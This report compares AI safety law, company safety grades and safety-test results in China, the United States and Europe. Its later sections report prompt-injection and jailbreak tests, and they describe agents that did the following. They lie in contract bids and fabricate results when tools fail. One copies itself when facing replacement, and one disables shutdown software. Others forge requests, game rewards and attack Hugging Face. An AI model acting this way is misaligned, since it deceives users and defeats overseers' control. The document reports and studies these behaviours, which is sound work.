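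Governments don't control when earthquakes happen, so natural disasters can help separate how well governments handle accidents from how often accidents begin. Kahn (2005, *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*) studied deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Richer countries had as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

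This supports Drexel and Kelley's claim about the aftermath of accidents, but the effect of democracy is hard to separate from that of wealth. Rich countries can afford stronger buildings and better hospitals, and they are more often democracies. Kahn's study accounted for income and geography, but even at the same income, democracies may have more competent officials, whose work would save lives under any system. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) reviewed earlier research and found that good government and democracy make countries less vulnerable, while corruption makes them more vulnerable. It also found that countries with larger public sectors were better at preventing harm from extreme events.

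There is more evidence linking industrial accidents to poverty and corruption than to regime type. *The Risk Implications of Globalisation* examined 105 disasters that each killed many people and concluded that workers in industrialising countries face much greater hazards than those in developed countries. *Dying for Globalization*, which covers 137 countries, argues that global economic ties can lead to poor governance and breaches of safety rules. Across 98 countries, technological disasters are more likely where public officials are more corrupt. These conditions also occur in democracies. But if censorship keeps some accidents out of international databases, autocracies will look safer than they are.

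### How far AI resembles these technologies

The evidence that authoritarian states handle accidents badly is stronger than the evidence that they have more of them. Free reporting seems to explain most of the difference in handling. At Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk, people who could have protected themselves did not know that they needed to. Prevention depends more on a regulator that can stop unsafe operations and on standards that outsiders can check. Yang's agency was never independent of the Communist Party, but it could ground an airline, whereas Japan's regulator deferred to TEPCO even though Japan is a democracy.

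AI developers are in some ways like Chinese airlines in the early 1990s, growing very fast under rules that have not kept up. But the pressures that helped to reform those airlines are mostly missing for AI. Boeing wanted Chinese airlines to be safe because it sold them planes, while American AI companies compete with Chinese ones. AI also has no equivalent yet of aviation's international standards, or of the single body that could audit airlines from any country.

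The FAA could reward improvement by restoring an airline's access to the American market, as it did for South Korea within four months. Section 1532 bars DeepSeek by name, so better testing would not by itself get the company back into the Defense Department's systems. A ban that depended on test results would give Chinese developers more reason to be careful, though it would not reduce the risk of espionage.

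AI accidents are also harder to count than plane crashes, because many can stay within a company's own network. AI is more like coal mining in this way. A government that punished companies for every incident they reported might get unreliable statistics, as happened with the death ceilings. This is why aviation regulators often protect pilots who report their own mistakes.

AI developers don't have decades of experience with similar systems to learn from. An airliner's basic design stays in service for many years, so lessons from one crash can prevent another, while AI developers replace their models every few months. Regulators could also ground the 737 Max until Boeing fixed its software, but they could not halt all use of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

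## Whether safety laws and company practice differ by country

Aviation and nuclear power became safer where regulators could stop unsafe operations and outsiders could check the standards. China, the European Union and several American states now have rules for the developers of large AI models. These rules can be compared by what they require developers to do before an accident, and by how much they address loss of control rather than the content models produce.

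### What Chinese law makes developers test

The registration and security assessment that Remler describes come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. These measures date from August 2023 and are China's main binding rules for chatbots and similar systems. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that these requirements apply to public-facing models that could sway public opinion. A developer has to show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, treats customers fairly, respects individual rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

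A technical standard from April 2025 turns these aims into tests covering 31 categories of risk. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge whether a developer has met the binding rules, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Max Tegmark chairs. Companies that break China's AI and data rules can lose their licences, have their apps removed from app stores, or be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover.

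China's national rules don't require a developer to find out whether a model could escape its operators' control. In mid-2026, Future of Life Institute found that no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed the risks of frontier AI. Local rules don't fill the gap. Shenzhen requires an assessment of high-risk AI applications but doesn't specify the risks, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are all outside its jurisdiction. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception and self-replication among the capabilities of concern, but its detailed requirements cover only cyberattacks.

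The 2023 measures also apply too late to prevent some accidents. A company that uses a new model only internally has no public service to register. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a Chinese developer could have the same kind of accident before registration. The Cybersecurity Law, which China amended in October 2025, mentions monitoring and assessing AI risks, but only as one part of its much broader scope.

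Chinese enforcement has followed the same priorities. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026 because of rules on labelling AI-generated content and rules for particular industries.

Chinese regulators can still act quickly when they notice an accident risk. In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data, and regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. Zhang and colleagues report that the regulators cited data security. The restrictions applied to organisations that used the agent and did not change how anyone developed it.

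### Loss of control in Chinese guidance

Chinese officials have written a good deal about losing control of AI, but mostly in non-binding documents. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, by the cybersecurity standards committee TC260. The first edition, in 2024, said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The second, in 2025, added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. It also made preventing loss of control a principle of governance and asked developers to test regularly for this risk.

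Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced the third edition of TC260's framework on 14 September 2026. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 writes that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether it advances beyond what they can foresee and control. A new appendix covers the risks of AI agents.

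The framework has slightly more force than the word "voluntary" suggests. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), law scholar Wen Yuheng describes it as a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Chinese companies also often comply early with guidance and draft rules to stay on good terms with regulators. But a company can follow a general recommendation to test its models without publishing the results or stopping work if the results are bad.

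China's emergency planning has similar limits. Since February 2025, the national emergency plan has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260's guidelines for generative AI services divide incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and advise companies on how to prepare for, detect, respond to and recover from them. Zhang and colleagues think this is a useful foundation, but that China has done too little to reduce catastrophic risks during model development.

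China's rules for agents are moving faster. In May 2026 three government bodies issued joint guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a risk and tell developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first in the world. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, says that in November officials were also preparing standards for the whole process from development to deployment, but it gives no timetable.

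A proposed export rule in China comes closer to a binding law on loss of control. On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed banning exports of AI that is good at attacking computer systems, escaping sandboxes (isolated test environments) or copying itself. Many other frontier models would need a licence (Colville, *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*). The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). The bans and licences were still a draft, but companies had to start registering such exports immediately (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

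An export ban wouldn't stop a company from building a model like this and running it inside China. It might still improve safety practice, because a developer would have to measure how well its model escapes sandboxes to know whether it could sell the model abroad. The US Commerce Department used trade law in a similar way in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after the model's release, under an export-control directive that cited national security.

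### What Europe and the American states require

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means.

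The Code directly covers loss of control, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, a developer that signs must write a safety framework that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework must sort risks into tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. The developer must also estimate when it will reach that tier, which gives the authorities time to prepare.

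Signatories have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the main duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law covers catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control, and applies even to models that a company uses only internally. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attack on Hugging Face probably would not have met that test.

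New York's RAISE Act is almost identical but gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires independent audits. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed SB 315 among the state laws in force or due to take effect.

| Rule | Binding | In force in December 2026 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI measures | Yes | Yes | Content, fairness and users' rights |
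| China: basic security standard | Formally no, in practice largely yes | Yes | The same aims, as detailed tests |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No | Published September 2026 | Many risks, including loss of control |
| China: emergency guidelines | No | Published September 2025 | Security incidents |
| China: AI export controls | Registration only | Bans and licences still a draft in October 2026 | Exports of powerful models, including those that escape sandboxes |
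| EU: AI Act duties for the most powerful models | Yes | Yes | Systemic risks, including loss of control |
| California: SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control |
| New York: RAISE Act | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Yes | In force or pending in July 2026 | Catastrophic risks, with independent audits |

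As written, the laws in Europe and California do more than China's to make developers prepare for a loss of control. But California enforces frameworks that developers write for themselves, and vague commitments are hard to violate. California's maximum fine is 1 million dollars per violation, which is very little for a large developer.

These laws can also apply to foreign developers. The AI Act covers any company that offers a sufficiently powerful model in the EU, so American and Chinese developers can have the same duties there as Mistral, the leading French developer. A Chinese company that sells its models in Europe may have to plan for a loss of control even though Chinese law doesn't require it. The EU would find this hard to enforce if the company only published its models' weights and had no office or customers in Europe.

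### How nine companies score on safety practice

Laws show what governments want from developers, but companies may do more or less. The AI Safety Index of summer 2026 is the broadest comparison of their practices. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, in six areas that range from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, and averaged them.

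| Company | Country | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States (American owner, based in London) | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 |

Even Anthropic earned only a C+, and the three failing companies came from three different regions. The institute rightly concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem, but the companies near the top are all American and the Chinese companies are all in the lower half.

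Mistral came last in the index despite being under the EU's strict law. The evidence for the index ended on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone, so the law may not have had time to work. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. The objection is partly fair, because one indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and stopping them is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But a company that publishes weights can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral had promised one.

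### How much of the difference is between countries

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. That is a large gap on this scale, but the American scores also vary widely. A standard way to compare the gap between countries with the spread within them starts by squaring each company's distance from the eight-company average of 1.39 and adding the results, which gives 4.72.

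The part that comes from the gap between the two countries is

*5 × (1.784 − 1.393)² + 3 × (0.740 − 1.393)² ≈ 2.04*

Country accounts for 2.04 of the total variance of 4.72, or about 43 percent. The other 57 percent or so comes from differences between companies in the same country, with 2.57 from the American companies and 0.11 from the Chinese ones.

A company's country helps predict its score but explains less than half of the variation. Anthropic and xAI are both American, yet Anthropic scored 2.01 points higher, nearly twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. xAI also scored lower than two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba.

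With only eight companies, the result depends heavily on which ones are included. Leaving out Google DeepMind, whose nationality is arguable, lowers the country's share to 39 percent, while leaving out xAI raises it to 74 percent. Three companies picked at random from the eight would score as low as the Chinese companies in 3 of the 56 possible combinations, or about 5 percent of the time. The gap is probably not just luck, but the evidence is weak by scientific standards.

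The 43 percent also does not measure the effect of operating under a particular government. The Chinese companies trail the leading American ones, and a company with a weaker model has less reason to test for the most dangerous capabilities. They also release their models' weights publicly more often. A Chinese company that caught up and kept its weights private might behave more like OpenAI, whatever the law required.

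### Where Chinese companies do nearly as well

The gap between the countries almost disappears in one of the six areas. The table shows the published letter grades converted to numbers and averaged by country. The figures are approximate because the letter grades are rounded.

| Area | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
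| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

Grades for "current harms" depend more than those for the other areas on how models behave and what has gone wrong with them. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C−, ahead of Meta with a D− and xAI with an F. Alibaba lost marks because one of its agents had acted without permission, but the reviewers thought the company had handled the incident properly. Many of the harms that counted against American companies were not accidents in the sense used here. For instance, the reviewers criticised xAI because people had used its model Grok to make sexual images of children.

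The gap is much wider in areas where grades depend on what a company chooses to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta describe in detail how they tested their leading models for help with biological weapons and hacking. The institute found no account of such tests for the leading models of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. Z.ai said it had released the same version that went through its final safety tests, but didn't describe those tests.

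This could mean that Chinese companies test less, or that they publish less. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results. If so, its F for risk assessment understates its work. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any risk evaluation results. Unpublished tests can still prevent accidents, but outsiders can't check their quality.

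Both explanations are probably partly true. An American company that publishes a long safety report has to do at least some of the testing it describes. A Chinese company whose regulator asks mainly about content has less reason to run other tests. The institute's reviewers thought the scores of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation, since neither company had its own safety framework. They described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity".

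### What the index misses

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses little about them. It sent all nine companies a survey to fill the gaps. Five answered, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company among them. Taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so companies that didn't reply lost marks and missed the chance to explain their practices.

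Some other indicators suit Western companies better, such as whether a company has reported to the G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China, or signed the EU's Code of Practice. The institute tried to correct for this by giving the reviewers a summary of Chinese law in each area. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. However, the panel doesn't represent the full range of opinion on AI. Axios points out that several members have serious fears about advanced AI and that the institute has long campaigned on the subject.

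The biggest problem with using the index to predict accidents is that it rates OpenAI best for risk assessment, yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face five weeks after the index stopped collecting evidence. Anthropic ranked first overall despite its own models' break-ins. The index did contain a warning sign, because OpenAI had told the institute that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use within the company.

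The scores still have some value as a rough measure of safety practice, but they leave out exposure, which is high for both companies. A score of 2.28 is also far below 4.0.

### Safety frameworks and promises to pause

The clearest difference between countries is in whether companies publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish one, including the Chinese companies Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. Eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese companies, never published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't sign.

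*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that existed against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

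The frameworks were particularly weak on loss of control, where most companies described research they hoped to do instead of precautions they would take. Few said who could overrule a decision to release a model, and seven of the twelve did not mention internal audits. Most American companies have a framework, but these gaps make that a smaller advantage than it might seem.

Nine of the twelve companies were American, and their scores ranged from 11 to 34 percent. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy, came third with 24 percent, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. But the assessors worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped write G42's framework, and this probably raised G42's score.

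A good framework also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its safety tests, although it had promised in its framework to share the results. They graded only the documents, so they may have underrated companies that do more than they promise.

Since then the strongest promises have become weaker, including those of four American-owned developers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It would now only consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework leaves room to relax its requirements if a competitor takes greater risks. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also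 retreated.

Anthropic justified the change by saying that one company can't solve a problem that requires everyone to act together. This is the logic of the race model. But each company can now point to the others to justify itself. METR's policy director warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which risk rises so gradually that no single step prompts anyone to stop.

The weaker pledges narrow the practical difference between American and Chinese developers, though the Americans still publish far more. The pledges don't rule out a pause, and OpenAI paused training in September 2026 regardless of the provisions on competitors in its framework.

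### Chinese work on safety frameworks

Chinese researchers have written a risk framework, though the leading companies haven't. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a model for developers. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross, with detailed thresholds for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. A developer whose model nears a yellow line should add safeguards and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release.

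Developers following the framework would also predict a model's capabilities before training it, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. The framework specifies which question sets they should use for biological risks. It is much closer to the American frameworks than to the content tests in Chinese law, so Chinese specialists clearly know what such a policy should contain. Getting companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba to adopt one is harder.

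So far those companies have signed only general commitments. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised through a state-backed industry alliance to assess their models' safety before release and keep testing them afterwards. The text was revised in July 2025 at a meeting of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and five more companies signed. The new version includes more assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which concerns misuse more than accidents.

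China also has a Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, headed by Yi Zeng. China's standards allow developers to hire outside assessors. The American and British institutes have gone further with some developers, testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for dangerous capabilities. Those tests depend on the company's cooperation, whereas Chinese developers are legally required to complete the assessment before a public launch.

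Zhang and colleagues want China to combine the two approaches by making safety frameworks and tests for catastrophic risks compulsory. This would be easier in China than in the United States in one respect, because Chinese regulators can already refuse a model. A developer in California needs no approval and can publish its risk assessment on the day it releases the model.

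## Whether Chinese and American models behave differently in safety tests

The company grades depend heavily on what developers publish, and Chinese developers publish very little. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The article gives no comparable figure for American companies.

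Outsiders can get around this by testing the models themselves. Most of their tests measure how well a model resists misuse, and fewer measure behaviour that could cause an accident without an attacker.

### What the American government found

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to derail them. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. R1-0528 also answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used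 a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The results of CAISI's July 2026 test of GLM-5.2 were much more mixed. CAISI put the model in a simulated office and hid attacks in its emails, calendar and documents. From 31 publicly available attacks, the testers chose those that worked best against each model in practice scenarios, then used them in the real test. None hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers also used an automated system that keeps inventing new attacks for a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer against it than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This part covered only one malicious task, so it is weaker evidence.

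GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 obviously malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved building exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Its safeguards seem to react more to malicious wording than to dangerous work. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

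So within ten months, a Chinese company had released a model without the weakness to public hijacking attacks that CAISI had found in DeepSeek's. This makes it hard to argue that the weakness follows from the Chinese system of government. But the two tests involved different companies, and DeepSeek itself may have improved less. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for the safety organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but each of three simple attacks got past its safeguards at least 98 percent of the time. One was a jailbreak already shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model.

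GLM-5.2's good result may also be partly due to the choice of attacks. A developer can train a model to ignore published attacks, and Remler suspects that Chinese developers patch their models to match published tests. But GLM-5.2 resisted newly invented attacks too, which suggests that Z.ai did more than patch it against known ones.

### How open weights distort the comparison

A model that people use through its developer's own service can have two layers of protection. Training teaches the model itself to refuse some requests, and the company can add separate filters that check what goes in and what comes out. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the trained model without the filters. The rate that a tester measures therefore depends on both layers:

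*share of harmful requests answered = share the model would answer × share the filters let through*

Suppose two identical models would each answer 20 percent of harmful requests, but one has filters that block three quarters of the requests it would have answered. That model will answer 5 percent, while the other will answer 20 percent and look four times as dangerous, even though both developers trained their models equally well.

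CAISI tested Chinese and American models under different conditions in its evaluation of GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and added no filters, but it tested the American models' safeguards with the filters that ordinary customers get. CAISI explains this in its report and warns that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. It also ran DeepSeek's weights locally in its 2025 test, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

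Filters could explain the whole of the 2025 gap only if they stopped more than nine-tenths of the hijackings, and more than nine-tenths of the jailbreaks, that got past the American models themselves. That is a lot to expect, though not impossible. One of the American models, gpt-oss, also has open weights, which makes it less likely that filters explain everything. But NIST's summary gives only averages, so gpt-oss may have done much worse than the others.

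Struppek and colleagues attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service, and any filters there stopped almost none of the attacks. Testing the weights without a service's filters therefore probably doesn't make DeepSeek's models look much worse than they are. It could still be unfair to Z.ai, whose service may have better filters.

CAISI's method suits a business choosing between running GLM-5.2 on its own machines and paying for Opus 4.8, because the business needs to know how each model behaves as delivered. The method doesn't show whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully, which would require testing both countries' models with the filters off. The effect of missing filters comes from the decision to release the weights, and American companies sometimes release theirs too. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's own refusals, so CAISI describes its safeguard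 results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

### Other reasons for caution about CAISI's results

GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, but CAISI compared its safeguards with those of GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus, the oldest from February 2026. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how advanced each company's models are rather than its country, as with the company grades.

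CAISI's political role is another reason for caution. When it released the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The government has since renamed the centre, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include assessing "U.S. and adversary" systems, looking for back doors in adversaries' systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index did not show the widening capability gap that CAISI had reported.

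CAISI's political mandate is more likely to affect which models it tests and which results it emphasises than to make its measurements wrong. CAISI reported that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, a finding that an agency seeking only to embarrass Chinese companies would probably have left out.

### Differences within each country

A public contest avoids some of these problems. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 American and Chinese models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and, in most scenarios, hid this from its user in its final answer. For example, an agent might mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and then leave it out of its summary. The organisers concealed the models' names so that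 contestants could not deliberately target a particular company or country.

Every model failed at least once. Attacks worked 0.5 percent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the best and worst results both came from American models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was in between, at 4.8 percent. Even a low rate is worrying for an agent that reads many messages from strangers. If an agent faced ten independent attacks, the chance of at least one success would be 5 percent at Opus's rate, 39 percent at Kimi's and 59 percent at Gemini's. But the contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't, so these rates overstate the risk in ordinary use.

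After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues took up to 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and tried them on all 13 models and two others. The success rates were much higher because this test used only attacks that had already succeeded.

| Model | Developer | Country | Weights | Success rate of reused attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | United States | Closed | 2.5% |
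| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | United States | Closed | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | Moonshot | China | Open | 30% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | Moonshot | China | Open | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | United States | Closed | 45% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Amazon | United States | Closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL | Alibaba | China | Open | 53% |

The American models in the table range from 2.5 to 51 percent and the Chinese ones from 30 to 53 percent. It is therefore hard to predict how easily a model can be hijacked from knowing only that it is American, but easier if it is Chinese, because none of the Chinese models came close to the best American ones. But all the Chinese models had open weights, and Dziemian and colleagues found that open-weight models, including Meta's SecAlign-70B, were generally less robust. So the cause may be something that open-weight models share.

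Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85 percent on a test of difficult science questions, but in the contest the American model, Gemini, was nearly twice as easy to hijack. Part of the difference came from tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, which Kimi K2 could not attempt. Without those tasks, Gemini would still have had the worst rate of all the models, but by a much smaller margin. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack overall, though this could be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more. Google's results fit this view, since the success rate of reused attacks fell from 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro.

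OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped to design the contest's scenarios, which might have favoured their models, although Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did badly anyway. CAISI also took part in the research and summarised it in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI wrote that the models "differed sharply" but didn't mention that an American model did worst. It singled out only DeepSeek's models as vulnerable, based on its own earlier test. A mandate to study adversaries could produce this kind of selective emphasis.

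Hijacking is somewhat relevant to accidents, because an agent that obeys any instruction it comes across could also go wrong after reading text that nobody planted as an attack. Jailbreaks are less relevant, because they require a user who is trying to get around the safeguards.

### Deception, shutdown and unauthorised action

Missing filters should distort tests of accident-prone behaviour less than they distort tests of misuse, because a filter designed to catch questions about dangerous viruses won't detect an agent inventing a result or switching off a monitoring program.

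Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits of their permissions, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. Reuters found no evidence that such an agent had escaped to the wider internet. Several of the studies also included American models.

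In one of these, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents compete for a customer's contract. Each agent knew what the customer needed and what its own product could do. Agents made at least one false claim in 88 percent of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 88 percent with Kimi K2 and 84 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points after the agents had learned from earlier rounds. The American models produced similar results. A false claim in a bid is an accident only if the company using the agent didn't want it to lie, but a company could easily be sued over promises it never meant to make.

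In a study closer to everyday accidents, researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools or missing files. Agents running Chinese models and agents running American models both guessed at answers, simulated results or fabricated files instead of reporting that they could not finish. The researchers distinguished this from ordinary AI mistakes because the agents had information showing that the task had failed. An engineer who relied on such a result might not discover the problem until something broke.

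Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in March 2025 that an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B found information that it was about to be replaced and copied itself to another computing environment without being told to. Their experiments included Chinese, American and French models, and all of the agents could still be stopped.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also tested models against the yellow and red lines in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) covered 18 models, eight of them Chinese, nine American and one French. No model crossed a red line, and most stayed below the yellow line for both deception and self-replication. The exceptions were some reasoning models, a type that both Chinese and American developers make. Newer models scored worse than older ones on hacking and manipulation,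 so a model's type and age seemed to matter regardless of its country.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at the same laboratory, updated this work with 13 newer models. They found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas if 1 to 5 percent of its training examples were flawed. A developer in any country could let that much bad data through by accident, so checking data carefully may be important. The researchers also found that safety reminders gave only superficial protection against the unsafe habits that agents pick up as they build up memories and make their own tools.

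DeepSeek V4.1 Flash disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in 2 percent when the testers told it to allow the shutdown, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The tests were run by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that says it is independent. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had instructions not to interfere. Fangcun found the model safer than earlier versions of V4 in several tests. These rates can't show whether DeepSeek's model is worse than American ones, because Geo News gives no figures for American models in the same tests.

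Developers' own reports suggest that some of this behaviour has a common cause in reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. DeepSeek disclosed in September 2026 that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards while looking for answers. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* connects such incidents with reward hacking. OpenAI named it as a main reason for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Alibaba's Qwen team has called it "an inevitable consequence" of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal. Chinese technical papers describe agents that exploited network access they already had and sometimes crashed internal systems, but Colville found none that described an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment.

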